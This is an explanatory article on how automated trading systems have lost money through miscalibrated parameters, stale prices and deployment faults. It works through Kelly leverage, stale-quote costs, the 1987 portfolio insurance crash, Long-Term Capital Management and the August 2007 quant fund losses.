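# How automated trading systems have lost money on wrong models and old data

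## How automated traders lose money on wrong models and old data

An automated trading system is a computer program that decides what to buy and sell, and how much, by applying fixed rules or a statistical model to data. Some trade thousands of times a second, while others adjust a portfolio of shares once a month. According to Pittman (2017), in *Quantitative Investment Models, Errors, and the Federal Securities Laws*, roughly a third of institutional money managers emphasise such methods, and almost all the rest use models somewhere in their research or risk control.

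Documented losses range from the 1987 stock market crash to language models that traded in 2025 and 2026. Many resulted from numbers in a model that did not match the market, or from outdated data. Some happened because the wrong software was running in live trading, which is easy to confuse with a bad model.

### Basic trading terms

To take a *short position*, a trader borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less. Because the share's price can rise without limit, so can the trader's loss. *Futures* are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date, and the trader puts down only a deposit, known as margin. An *option* gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a fixed price. The seller of the option must honour it, and the owner will use it only when doing so is profitable.

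*Leverage* is the size of a trader's positions divided by the trader's own capital. A trader who holds $5 million of shares on $1 million of capital has leverage of 5, and a 20% fall in those shares wipes out the capital. Well before that point, the lender or exchange sends a *margin call*, a demand for more cash, and a trader who cannot pay has to sell at whatever price buyers offer.

A *market maker* posts two prices at once, one at which it will buy and a slightly higher one at which it will sell, and makes its money from the gap between them (the spread). *Volatility* is the standard deviation of returns, usually over a year, and measures how widely prices swing. *Value at risk* is a model's estimate of the loss that a portfolio will exceed on only a small, stated share of days, such as one in a hundred.

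### One order, from data to market

Take a fund that trades shares by program, and follow a single order through it.

Pittman describes managers who draw prices, company accounts, analysts' estimates and exchange rates from hundreds or thousands of sources, many of them outside vendors. Maximilian Goehmann, a doctoral researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), says in LSE's *AI and the stock market* (2025) that typical data defects include duplicated quotes, missing values and inconsistent timestamps. A price can also be accurate but an hour old, and a program can't distinguish it from a fresh one unless it checks the time attached to it.

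A predictive model then turns the data into a forecast of returns. The forecast depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers such as the weight given to a low share price relative to earnings. These can be wrong from the start or become wrong later. Pittman gives the example of an industry in trouble, whose shares look cheap by historical standards. A system whose model favours cheap shares buys more and more of them, even though the low prices reflect the industry's problems. Forecasts also become less profitable as rival managers find the same signal and buy the same shares, pushing prices up until there is no profit left.

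A separate risk model estimates how much the holdings' prices will move and how closely they will move together. It usually bases these estimates on past prices, so a few calm years produce a low estimate of risk even if the market is about to become volatile.

An optimizer (a program that trades off expected return against risk) uses the forecast and the risk estimate to set the size of the position. This step tends to magnify earlier mistakes, because the optimizer puts the most money where the estimated return is high and the estimated risk is low, and some of those estimates look attractive only because they are wrong.

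In the next step, execution, software turns the target position into orders and sends them to an exchange. Faulty code can send an order twice, reverse buy and sell, or run an old version of a program, as it did at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012.

Finally, the order reaches the market, where the fund can lose money even if all its machines are working correctly. A large purchase pushes up the price the fund pays. If other funds run similar models, they may all try to sell on the same day. If the fund's price is old, a faster trader will take the other side of the trade.

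### Three kinds of fault

*Miscalibration* means that a model's parameters or predicted probabilities do not match the market it trades in. The software runs as designed but uses the wrong numbers. *Stale data* is old information that a system treats as current, and it can cause even an excellent model to make bad trades. A *deployment fault* occurs when the wrong code or settings run in live trading, which can happen however good the model is.

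Stale data, miscalibration and deployment faults overlap a little. A volatility estimate drawn from a calm decade, for example, is both old information and a badly set parameter. In practice, the three differ in how they are fixed. Stale data needs a fresh feed, miscalibration needs new estimates (or less trust in the estimates), and a deployment fault needs someone to find and replace the code.

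A deployment fault is hard to find because it often looks like miscalibration from outside. Suppose a model should give some factor a weight of 0.5 and the live system uses 0.05. The trades are the same whether a researcher chose that number on bad evidence or a programmer misplaced a decimal point. The program keeps running and produces plausible portfolios that do somewhat worse than they should. Sound models also have bad years, so poor results alone do not point to a bug. The natural reaction is to blame the market or adjust the model, but adjusting a sound model to compensate for broken code adds a second error.

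Pittman compares errors in investment software to the case of the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft NASA lost in 1999 after one part of its software mixed up metric and imperial units. The mistake went unnoticed for months because it contributed only a small part of a much larger number, and the craft missed its target by sixty miles after a journey of 416 million miles. Investment software can easily contain similar mistakes, since it can run to millions of lines and Pittman cites a rate of about one defect per thousand lines in good commercial code. In 2011, the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought its first enforcement cases over errors in quantitative models, against the fund manager AXA Rosenberg and its co-founder, and these also involved a programming error.

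Pittman notes that some managers reproduce a model's results on a separate system. This is a fairly direct way to test why a fund lost money. If the approved model produces different orders from the live one when given the same inputs, the fault is in deployment. If the orders match, the problem is in the data or the model, or the fund was unlucky.

### What a wrong volatility costs

The damage one bad parameter can do is easiest to see when a trader has found a good investment and only has to decide how much of it to hold.

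The standard answer is the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956: choose the bet that makes capital grow fastest over the long run. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, who first used it for counting cards, derives the version for investments. Write *f* for leverage, *m* for the expected return in excess of the interest rate, and *s* for volatility. Capital then grows, over and above interest, at the rate

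growth = *f* × *m* − ½ × *f*² × *s*²

The first term is the gain from holding more of a profitable asset, and the second is the loss that swings cause when returns compound. A 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99% of the money. With five times the leverage, these become a 50% gain and a 50% loss, which leave 75%. The swings are five times as large but the loss is twenty-five times as large, which is why leverage is squared in the second term.

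Growth is highest when *f* equals *m* divided by *s*². For an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20%, that is 0.05 / 0.04, or 1.25, and capital grows by about 3.1% a year. If the trader wrongly assumes that volatility is 10%, the same rule gives 0.05 / 0.01, or leverage of 5. The investment's actual return and volatility have not changed, so true growth is 5 × 0.05 − ½ × 25 × 0.04, or −0.25. The capital shrinks at a continuous rate of 25% a year, leaving about 78% of it after a typical year and about 47% after three.

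The table repeats the sum for other assumptions. True volatility is 20% in every row.

| Volatility the trader assumes | Leverage chosen | Growth the trader expects | Growth the trader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.31 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 1.25 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 15% | 2.22 | 5.6% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 5.00 | 12.5% | −25% |

A fund that is too cautious gives up some growth, but one that isn't cautious enough can lose everything. The most dangerous row has the highest projected growth, so anyone who compares strategies by that figure will be drawn to it.

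The same trader also underestimates value at risk. At leverage 5 and an assumed volatility of 10%, a model with normally distributed returns predicts a loss of more than about 7% of capital on one day in a hundred. When the true volatility is 20%, losses that large occur on about one day in eight.

The trader would probably notice the error quickly, because a month of daily prices is enough to tell a volatility of 20% from one of 10%. But at leverage 5, an ordinary month moves the capital up or down by about 29%, so the trader may already face a margin call by the time the error is clear. Errors in the expected return do less damage for their size (doubling *m* doubles the leverage, whereas halving *s* quadruples it), but they are far harder to detect. Ten years of data on an investment with 20% volatility still leave a standard error of about six percentage points on its average yearly return,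 more than the 5% expected return in the example.

Thorp expects those errors to be mostly optimistic, because traders pick strategies that did well in past data, partly by luck, and because strategies that work attract more money, and competition from that money erodes the returns. He advises holding between half and all of the calculated amount, since halving the bet gives up only a quarter of the growth when the estimates are right. Even half can be too much, as in the example, where half of 5 is 2.5 and growth at 2.5 is exactly zero.

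Estimation errors slow the growth of a trader's money even when the estimates are right on average. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) models a bettor who is offered even odds, must estimate the chance of winning, and sits out whenever the estimate is unfavourable. According to its formula, when the typical error in the estimate is as large as the true edge, the bettor keeps only about 24% of the growth that perfect knowledge would bring.

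If anything, this analysis makes leverage look better than it is, because Thorp's formula assumes that prices move without jumps and that the trader can adjust the position continuously at no cost. A real market can drop overnight, and at leverage 5 a 20% drop wipes out the trader's capital.

### What an old price costs

If each price change is independent of the one before, some changes cancel out, so the typical price move during a delay grows with the square root of the delay's length. A delay four times as long typically doubles the error.

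The typical error in an hour-old price is the asset's annual volatility divided by the square root of the number of trading hours in a year. A stock exchange that opens 6.5 hours a day on 252 days a year trades for 1,638 hours, so the error is about 0.5% at 20% annual volatility and about 2.5% at 100%. Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock, or 8,760 hours a year, which lowers the figures to about 0.2% and 1.1%. If a language model's latest prices date from a year before its training cutoff, the typical error is about a full year's volatility.

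An error of half a percent can lose money for anyone who has posted a firm offer, even though the old price is too high about as often as it is too low. The errors would roughly cancel if the trader's orders met random customers, but other people choose whether to accept a firm offer. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) treats a posted quote as an option given away to the rest of the market. Traders who can see the current price use the old quote when it favours them and leave it alone otherwise, so the market maker loses on the bad errors without gaining from the good ones.

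Suppose a market maker sets its prices 0.1% either side of an hour-old price, and the typical error in that price is 0.5%. An ordinary customer, who trades for unrelated reasons, pays it 0.1% on average. By their formula for the expected loss, a trader who knows the current price takes an average of about 0.31% of the order's value each time they look at the quote, including the times when it is not worth trading. The market maker therefore needs about three ordinary customers to cover its loss to one informed trader. If it refreshes the price every minute instead, the typical error falls by a factor of about eight, but the expected loss falls by a factor of about ninety, because most of the remaining errors are smaller than the 0.1% margin.

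That calculation assumes a fixed order size. Large errors lose even more money when the other side can also choose how much to trade, as happens with automated market makers on blockchains. These are pools of two assets in which a formula sets the price from the pool's own reserves, so the price changes only when somebody trades. *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (2022) compares them to market makers that never update their quotes. Whenever the price moves elsewhere, the pool's price is stale. An outside trader keeps buying until the pool has caught up, so a wider gap means more profit per unit and more units traded. The loss per event therefore grows with the square of the gap, as *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (2026) derives. Since the gap grows with the square root of the delay, doubling the delay doubles the loss.

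On ordinary stock exchanges, traders constantly race to exploit tiny delays. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, studied nine weeks of message records from the London Stock Exchange for 2015. Unlike normal trading data, these records include failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they show who lost each race as well as who won. An average share in the FTSE 100 index of large companies had about one race a minute to trade on an old quote or withdraw it. The winner was most often ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average prize was about £2. Races nevertheless made up about 22% of trading volume and cost investors roughly 0.005% of the value they traded. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, had blamed the design of exchanges, which handle orders one at a time. They proposed matching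 orders in batches, for example every tenth of a second, so that being a few millionths of a second faster would no longer decide who gets the trade.

The square-root rule is a model, and real prices depart from it. Adadurov and colleagues compared four blockchain pools with prices on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, from June to August 2026. The Binance price did not change in 73% of seconds. Cutting a delay from twelve seconds to one removed 84.5% of the expected price error in their data, compared with about 71% under the square-root rule.

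## 1987 and 1998: portfolio insurance and Long-Term Capital Management

In the 1980s, many pension funds wanted to profit from a rising stock market without risking a large loss. A *put option*, the right to sell at a fixed price, offers this protection. If a fund owns $100 million of shares and a put that lets it sell them for $90 million, it can lose at most $10 million plus the price of the option. *Portfolio insurance* was a way to get roughly the same protection without buying the option. The fund used a computer model to calculate how much to sell as the market fell and how much to buy back as it rose, so that its gains and losses would match those of a fund that owned a put.

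### How to copy a put option

The method comes from the formula for pricing options that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. Over a short interval, a certain mix of shares and cash gains and loses the same amount as the option does. For a fund that wants shares plus a put, the part of its shares that it should leave exposed to the market is

hedge ratio = N(*d*), where *d* = [ln(*P*/*K*) + (*r* + ½*s*²)*T*] / (*s*√*T*)

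Here *P* is the current value of the shares, *K* is the floor, *r* is the interest rate, *s* is volatility and *T* is the number of years left. N(*d*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *d*. The ratio is close to 1 when the shares are worth far more than the floor and close to 0 when they are worth far less.

The fund has $100 million of shares, a floor of $90 million and a year to go. If volatility is 15% and the interest rate is, for simplicity, zero, then *d* is 0.777 and the hedge ratio is 0.78. The fund keeps all its shares but cancels the market risk on 22% of them by selling stock index futures (contracts on the value of a whole list of shares).

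Now the market falls by 10% within a few days. The shares are worth $90 million, *d* drops to 0.075, and the ratio drops to 0.53. The fund needs futures against 47% of its shares, or $42.3 million. The futures it has already sold cover $19.7 million, so it must sell another $22.6 million, a quarter of the portfolio at its new value. This is in line with the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady Commission, which reported that a typical model required sales of more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall.

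The fund pays no premium for this protection, but it loses a little on each round trip because it sells after prices fall and buys after they rise. If volatility turns out to be 15%, those losses add up to about $2.0 million over the year, which is the put's value under the formula. If volatility turns out to be 30%, the same protection is worth about $7.0 million.

Most portfolio insurers used futures because they were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. Several insurers had no access to their clients' shares and could trade only futures.

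### What the formula assumed

Like the Kelly formula, this one assumes that prices move without jumps and that the fund can keep trading as they fall. It also assumes that volatility is constant and known, and that the fund can sell as much as it needs to at the current price.

All three assumptions failed on Monday, 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6%. With annual volatility of 15%, a normal day's move is a little under 1%. A fall this large was practically impossible under the model, and there was little warning in recent data, since the Brady Commission found that volatility before October was not especially high by historical standards.

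The main stock index future opened 7% down, according to FH Magazine, so no insurer could sell at the prices in between. If the fund in the example had followed its model perfectly through the first 10% fall, then been unable to trade while the market dropped another 22.6%, it would have had about $83 million left. The promised floor was about $88 million after the cost of the protection, and an uninsured fund would have had about $70 million. The copied option therefore gave some protection, but it fell short of the promised floor in the kind of market clients had bought it for.

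The worst failure was the shortage of buyers. According to the Brady Commission, portfolio insurers managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, an amount that had grown more than fourfold during 1987. By the close on Friday, 16 October, the market had dropped about 10% in three days. Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. They started Monday at least $8 billion behind, while the New York Stock Exchange's *specialists* (dealers responsible for keeping an orderly market in particular shares) had an estimated $3 billion at most to spend on shares. One client that had followed its adviser's instructions exactly all week learned over the weekend that it should sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

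Monday's sales were large and came from very few institutions. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40% of futures volume excluding trades by the exchange's market makers. Three of them sold $2.8 billion of that. Three insurers also sold just under $2 billion of actual shares, and one institution sold in 13 batches of almost $100 million each before stopping at about 2 p.m. The commission still concluded that the insurers sold only a small fraction of the amount their formulas required.

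Other traders could predict that the insurers would sell more, because the insurers' rules were well known and anyone could see they were behind on the sales those rules required. Some hedge funds and other institutions therefore sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices once the insurers had finished. Any strategy is open to this if it must sell at a known time whatever the price.

A single pension fund could have used the formula safely, because its orders would hardly have affected prices. But the funds using it together held $60 billion or more of shares, and each relied on being able to sell to somebody else. The Brady Commission called this an "illusion of liquidity". It also found that pension funds had bought more shares in the rising market because they believed they could sell quickly, so the insurance encouraged some of the risk it was supposed to limit.

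### An index built on old prices

Traders on 19 October also had stale data. The published Standard & Poor's (S&P) 500 index, which covers 500 large American companies, used each share's last traded price. At the opening, specialists faced so many more sell orders than buy orders that many of them did not open trading in their shares for up to an hour. Until they did, the index used Friday's closing prices for those shares.

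The futures had no such delay. Suppose half the shares in an index have opened 7% lower and the other half haven't opened, though they too would sell for 7% less. The published index shows a fall of 3.5%. If the futures are down 7%, they seem about 3.5% too cheap, but only because the index still uses old prices for the shares that haven't opened.

Some traders acted on the old price. *Index arbitrage* means buying the cheaper of the shares and the futures and selling the other, which usually keeps the two prices together. On Monday morning the futures looked cheaper than they ever had, so arbitrageurs sent orders to sell shares at the market price, planning to buy futures afterwards. They placed about $250 million of these orders through the exchange's automated order system before trading began. The specialists then opened the shares at much lower prices, in line with the futures. The arbitrageurs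 had sold for less than they expected, and at about 10:50 a.m. they rushed to buy futures to cover their positions. The futures price jumped, and by 11 a.m. it was above the index. The old price had helped to push shares down and then futures up within about an hour and a half.

By checking when each share had last traded, a trader could guard against old prices caused by delayed openings, but not against the lag that continued afterward. *Arbitrage, Nontrading, and Stale Prices* (Kleidon, 1992) shows that the index behaved like a moving average of the futures price for much longer than the delayed openings can explain. Kleidon traces the later lag to old *limit orders*, which are offers to buy at a stated price or lower.

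Suppose an investor offers to buy a share at $50, and bad news then makes it worth $45. If the investor is too slow to cancel, a seller gets $50. The exchange reports a new trade at $50, and the index includes it. The trade's timestamp is correct and recent, but the buyer chose the price before the news. Record volume and the exchange's slow procedures made this happen often enough to hold the index well above what the shares were worth. Kleidon found support for this explanation in both the index and the transaction records for individual shares.

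The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, had an interest in showing that its market had not led the crash. Its inquiry's *Final Report* (1988) also treats the discount at the opening as largely illusory. It attributes similar distortions, which recurred several times over the two days, to trading delays, slow reporting and some specialists' attempts to avoid large price gaps between trades.

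Some of the gap was real. On Monday afternoon, arbitrageurs withdrew because they were worried about delays in the order system. With fewer buyers, the futures fell to about 20 index points below the published index. On Tuesday, when the stock exchange barred brokers from using the system for index arbitrage on their own account, the discount reached 40 points. The Brady Commission took this as a sign that the two markets had become disconnected, and recommended coordinated trading halts and a single agency to oversee matters that affected both. In *One Market?*, Kleidon and Whaley (1992) put most of the blame on an outdated system for processing share orders. If they are right, better order processing would have helped more than a new regulator. Their evidence came later and was more detailed, while the commission had only 60 days. Stanford News reported that Kleidon considered the commission's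 report a rush to judgment.

### Did portfolio insurance cause the crash?

Portfolio insurers sold about $6 billion of shares and futures on 19 October 1987, out of roughly $41 billion traded in New York and Chicago. This was a large share for a handful of institutions, but other investors did most of the selling.

Bad news also preceded the crash. On 14 October, the US government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets expected, and the yield on 30-year government bonds rose above 10%, which made shares look less attractive. Mitchell and Netter (1989), in *Triggering the 1987 Stock-Market Crash*, point to a tax bill in Congress that would have made corporate takeovers more expensive. Shares of takeover targets fell on news of the bill, and the market's fall from 14 to 16 October was its largest over three days since 1940. This is good evidence about how the decline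 began, and the Brady Commission names the same bill as a trigger. It does less to explain why prices fell by more than a fifth on Monday 19 October, when there was no comparable news.

Stock markets abroad, where portfolio insurance was rare, also fell sharply. London was down about 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, and both Tokyo and London fell by just under 15% on Tuesday. Portfolio insurance cannot have caused those falls directly, but the timing suggests it may have contributed indirectly. Tokyo lost only 2.5% on Monday, before the worst of the American selling, and its large fall came afterwards. London had been closed on Friday because of a storm, so part of its Monday fall was a delayed response to Friday's drop in New York. The falls abroad are consistent with either a worldwide loss of confidence or American selling that spread to other countries.

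The 1929 crash, which happened without computers, is another reason for caution about blaming programmed selling for the 1987 crash. In October 1929, the Dow fell by 12.8% and then 11.7% on consecutive days. Santoni examined the theory that programmed selling produced a cascade in *The October Crash* (1988), and was struck by how closely 1987 resembled earlier panics. Congress's auditor, the GAO, attributed the 1987 crash to a mixture of economic, political, psychological and trading factors in *Financial Markets* (1988).

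Portfolio insurance probably made the 1987 crash faster and deeper, but nobody has shown that the market would have avoided a crash without it. The case against it as a product is much stronger, because its clients' losses depended only on whether they could sell when the formula required it.

### Long-Term Capital Management

The American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) began trading in 1994 under John Meriwether, a former head of bond arbitrage at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. His partners included Scholes and Robert Merton, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing options. On the day of the announcement, Merton warned his students that measuring a risk does not eliminate it, according to Harvard Magazine's *Risk without Reward* (2001). Less than a year later, LTCM had lost nearly all its capital.

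LTCM was only partly automated. Its models found trades and estimated risks, and people decided what to do. MacKenzie's *Arbitrage*, which draws on interviews with the partners, reports that Meriwether refused to trade on a price difference until he believed he knew why it existed, and that he considered experience of how the bond market worked more important than mathematics.

Most of the fund's trades were *convergence trades*, bets that the prices of two similar assets would move closer together. Newly issued US government bonds, for example, are easier to sell than slightly older ones, so investors pay a little extra for them. This premium should disappear as the new bond ages, so a trader can sell the new bond short and buy the older one. If interest rates change, one side gains about as much as the other loses.

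The profit on such a trade is tiny, because in the 1990s the two 30-year bonds seldom differed in yield by much more than a tenth of a percentage point. LTCM therefore borrowed heavily. MacKenzie describes a $5 billion bet on the *swap spread*, the gap between the yield on a government bond and the fixed interest rate that banks offer in swaps (contracts to exchange fixed for floating interest payments). The fund risked only $100 million to $125 million of its own capital, a leverage ratio of 40 to 50, and earned $35 million in eight months or less.

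Leverage multiplies losses too. A ten-year bond loses roughly 7% of its value when its yield rises by one percentage point. On $5 billion of such bonds, the fund loses about $35 million if the spread moves a tenth of a point the wrong way, which is around a third of the capital behind the trade. A move of three-tenths of a point would use up nearly all of it. The loss reverses if the fund can hold the position until the bonds mature, which is why the partners saw these trades as fairly safe, but the fund needs enough cash to meet every margin call until then.

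LTCM's investors earned about 40% a year after fees in 1995 and 1996, and slightly less than 20% in 1997. At the end of 1997, LTCM returned $2.7 billion to them, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). This reduced its capital to $4.8 billion, and because it kept its positions about the same size, its leverage rose to 28 to 1.

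### August and September 1998

On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued the rouble and stopped payments on some of its debt. Investors worldwide sold risky assets and bought the safest and most easily traded ones. LTCM had bet on the opposite in dozens of markets.

| Date in 1998 | Capital |
|---|---|
| 1 January | $4.8 billion |
| 31 July | $4.1 billion |
| 31 August | $2.3 billion |
| Late September, share left to the original owners | about $0.4 billion |

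The last figure follows from the terms of the rescue. On 23 September, in talks hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. At that price the remaining 10% was worth about $0.4 billion. This implies a loss of $4.4 billion since January, and Algorithmics' *Lessons from Funds* gives the same total.

Losses also raised the fund's leverage, even without new trades. At the end of August it still had over $125 billion of assets but only $2.3 billion of capital, a leverage ratio of about 54. LTCM tried to sell, but its positions were so large that it struggled to find buyers. Meanwhile, its lenders were asking for as much collateral as they could get.

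LTCM had maintained that its fund was about as risky as an unleveraged investment in the S&P 500. If that means volatility of 20% a year, which is fairly high for American shares, a fund with $4.1 billion of capital should typically gain or lose about $50 million a day and $240 million a month. Its one-day value at risk, at the one-in-a-hundred level, would be about $120 million. In August 1998 the fund lost $1.8 billion, more than seven times the typical monthly move. If returns were normally distributed, a month that bad would come less than once in a trillion years, so it is much more likely that LTCM's estimate of its risk was wrong.

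### Calm data and rising correlations

In *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, Jorion (2000) concludes that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short history and concentrated its bets. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets similarly concludes that losses in single markets were far larger than models based on calmer times had suggested, and that many markets moved against LTCM at once.

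The second of these can do more damage than the first. If a fund has *n* equal trades, each with a typical monthly gain or loss of *s*, and the correlation between any two of them is *c*, the typical result for the whole fund is

*s* × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*c*)

Suppose a fund holds 25 trades that each typically make or lose $20 million. If the trades are unrelated, gains on some offset losses on others, and the fund typically makes or loses $100 million in total. If every pair of trades has a correlation of 0.5, the total rises to $361 million. If each trade also becomes twice as volatile, it rises to $721 million. A risk manager who looked at each trade separately would see risk double, while the fund's total risk rose about sevenfold.

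Although LTCM's trades involved different countries and different kinds of asset, most were the same bet, that investors would accept less extra return (a smaller "spread") for holding assets that were risky or hard to sell. In quiet years, local events moved each spread separately, so the measured correlations were low. After Russia's default, investors everywhere wanted safe assets that were easy to sell, and the spreads widened together.

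Within each trade, a falling correlation could do similar harm. According to the University of Houston's *Case Study*, the partners believed that their long and short positions moved almost in step, leaving little risk. If two bonds are equally volatile, the risk of buying one and shorting the other is proportional to √(1 − *c*), where *c* is the correlation between them. A fall in the correlation from 0.99 to 0.96 doubles this risk. Most people would call both correlations "very high", and a few quiet years of data can easily fail to show how far the correlation drops in a crisis.

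Jorion also points out that LTCM used the same table of volatilities and correlations to choose its positions and to measure their risk. An optimizer favours positions whose risk the table underestimates, so measuring their risk with the same table repeats the error. Jorion compares the resulting positions to selling options, which brings in small, steady gains until an extreme event causes a large loss. The portfolio insurers of 1987 had instead tried to replicate buying an option.

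### The partners' explanation

LTCM's partners explained much of the loss differently. They believed other firms knew or could guess what the fund held and traded against it. If a fund must soon sell a bond, others can profit by selling first, and their sales add to the fund's losses.

There is some evidence that other firms targeted LTCM. It borrowed against securities with about 75 firms and traded derivatives (contracts such as swaps and options) with about 50, so many competitors knew part of its portfolio. Some of its futures positions were well over 10% of all outstanding contracts. By early September, its troubles were a major topic of conversation in the markets. A McGraw Hill textbook note reports that several hedge funds and banks' own trading desks reversed their convergence trades after Russia's default. But firms that held the same positions and wanted to cut their own risk would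 have placed the same orders, so the reversals alone do not prove that these traders were targeting LTCM.

The timing of LTCM's losses partly supports the partners' claim that other firms traded against the fund. LTCM lost $1.8 billion in August, before its difficulties were widely known, and about $1.9 billion in September, when they were. Firms trading against a fund they knew was in trouble could explain much of the September loss, but this is a poor explanation for August. Crowding is a reasonable one, because funds with similar trades could hurt each other without knowing who else held them. Quantitative equity funds had the same experience in August 2007.

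Even if the partners were entirely right, their risk model was wrong because it assumed that the fund's own holdings did not affect prices. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that LTCM's models underestimated the effect of its positions on the market. The two accounts call for different remedies. Longer price histories that included a few crises would have raised the estimates of volatility and correlation. They would not have shown what happens when a fund with $125 billion of assets has to sell and its competitors know it, because there had never been such a fund. LTCM needed smaller positions to guard against that danger.

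## 2007 to 2010: losses at quantitative equity funds

LTCM's positions were hard to sell, but in August 2007 a group of similar funds lost money on ordinary shares, which are usually among the easiest assets to sell. Some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds that pick shares by computer model had the worst week in their history. Newspapers reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

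Most of these funds were *market-neutral*, meaning that they bought shares their models ranked highly and took short positions of equal value in shares ranked poorly. If all shares fell by 5%, gains on the short positions would offset losses on the shares the fund owned, so its return depended only on the difference in performance between the two groups. Investors expected this to protect them from a falling market, but the funds lost heavily on days when the American market rose.

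Hedge funds do not publish their positions, so outsiders have to use prices to work out what happened. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple market-neutral strategy on several thousand American shares and used its results as a stand-in for the funds' own.

### A strategy that buys yesterday's losers

Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. If there are *N* shares, the position in each one is

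position = −(1/*N*) × (*r* − *a*)

where *r* is the share's return yesterday and *a* is the average return of all the shares. Suppose four shares returned +3%, +1%, 0% and −4%, an average of zero. For every $4 the strategy puts into the last share, it shorts $3 of the first and $1 of the second, and it leaves the third alone.

The strategy makes money when prices bounce back. If a pension fund sells a large block of shares in a hurry, the price often drops too far, and the buyer profits when it recovers. This is close to what a market maker does. But if the fund sells more the next day, the same shares fall again and the strategy loses money. A run of large losses therefore suggests that somebody is selling a lot of shares over several days, which is why Khandani and Lo found the strategy useful for detecting such sales.

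In 1995, the simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day, or 345% a year without compounding. Nobody could have earned this, because the simulation ignores trading costs and requires daily trades in almost 4,800 stocks. Most of the profit also came from the smallest companies, whose shares cost the most to trade. The decline in the simulated returns is more informative than their size. The average daily return fell to 0.57% in 1998, 0.44% in 2000, 0.15% in 2006 and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007.

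Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to competition, better trading technology, calmer markets and changes in how exchanges worked. In 1995, most exchanges quoted prices in steps of 12.5 cents, so anyone who bought from hurried sellers could earn a comfortable spread. By 2007, the step was one cent, and the market-neutral and related funds in one database had grown to more than $160 billion.

### Why thinner profits led to more leverage

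A manager whose strategy earns a quarter of what it used to can accept lower returns or borrow more. Many managers borrowed more because investors had grown used to the old returns.

A market-neutral fund's leverage is the sum of its long and short positions divided by its capital. A fund with $1 of capital, $1 of long positions and $1 of short positions has leverage of 2 to 1. Khandani and Lo treat this as unleveraged because it was the most that ordinary American margin rules allowed. At 8 to 1, the same fund has $4 on each side, and its gains and losses are four times as large. The simulated strategy needed leverage of 7.8 to 1 in 2006 and 9 to 1 in 2007 to match its 1998 return.

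Thorp's version of the Kelly formula sets leverage by dividing expected return by the square of volatility. Between 1998 and 2006, the strategy's average daily return fell by about three-quarters, while its daily volatility fell only from 0.84% to 0.52%. The best leverage under the formula was therefore about 30% lower in 2006 than in 1998, although the absolute figures mean little because the simulation leaves out trading costs. Matching the 1998 return in 2006, however, required almost four times as much leverage, which raised daily volatility from 0.84% of capital to about 2%.

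A manager who saw this danger still had a reason to keep borrowing. A fund that cut leverage while its rivals did not would report lower returns and perhaps lose clients to them. Khandani and Lo argue that an agreement among managers to cut leverage together would have failed because each would have gained by breaking it.

The risk models gave little warning, partly because of the funds' own trading. Funds that buy falling shares and sell rising ones dampen price swings, but only while they keep trading. As more money went into such strategies, measured volatility fell, and a risk model based on measured volatility then allows more leverage.

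### The week of 6 to 10 August 2007

Khandani and Lo ran the strategy through the week, first unleveraged and then at 8 to 1. They chose 8 to 1 because it was roughly the figure for 2006, and managers at the start of 2007 could not yet know how poor that year's returns would be.

| Day | Strategy, unleveraged | Strategy at 8 to 1 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
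| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

At 8 to 1 leverage, the strategy lost a little over a quarter of its capital in three days. A value-at-risk model based on the strategy's 2006 results and assuming normally distributed returns would have put the one-in-a-hundred daily loss at about 4% of capital. The losses on Wednesday and Thursday were each above 11%.

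David Viniar, then Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* that his firm was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A result that improbable mostly means the risk estimate was wrong, as with LTCM's loss in August 1998. Khandani and Lo conclude that either extreme returns are much more common than a normal distribution implies, or volatility sometimes jumps.

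By Friday night, prices had returned most of the way to where they started, so a fund's result for the week depended mainly on whether it had kept its positions. A fund that began with 8 to 1 leverage and held the same dollar amount of shares throughout lost 1.7% of its starting capital. One that halved its positions on Wednesday night lost 7.8%, and one that closed everything on Thursday night missed the recovery and lost 25.4%.

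A fund could not always keep its positions. As at LTCM, losses raised the leverage on unchanged positions, in this case from 8 to 1 to almost 11 to 1 by Thursday night, and lenders might not allow that. To get back to 8 to 1, the fund had to close about a quarter of its positions while other funds were trying to do the same.

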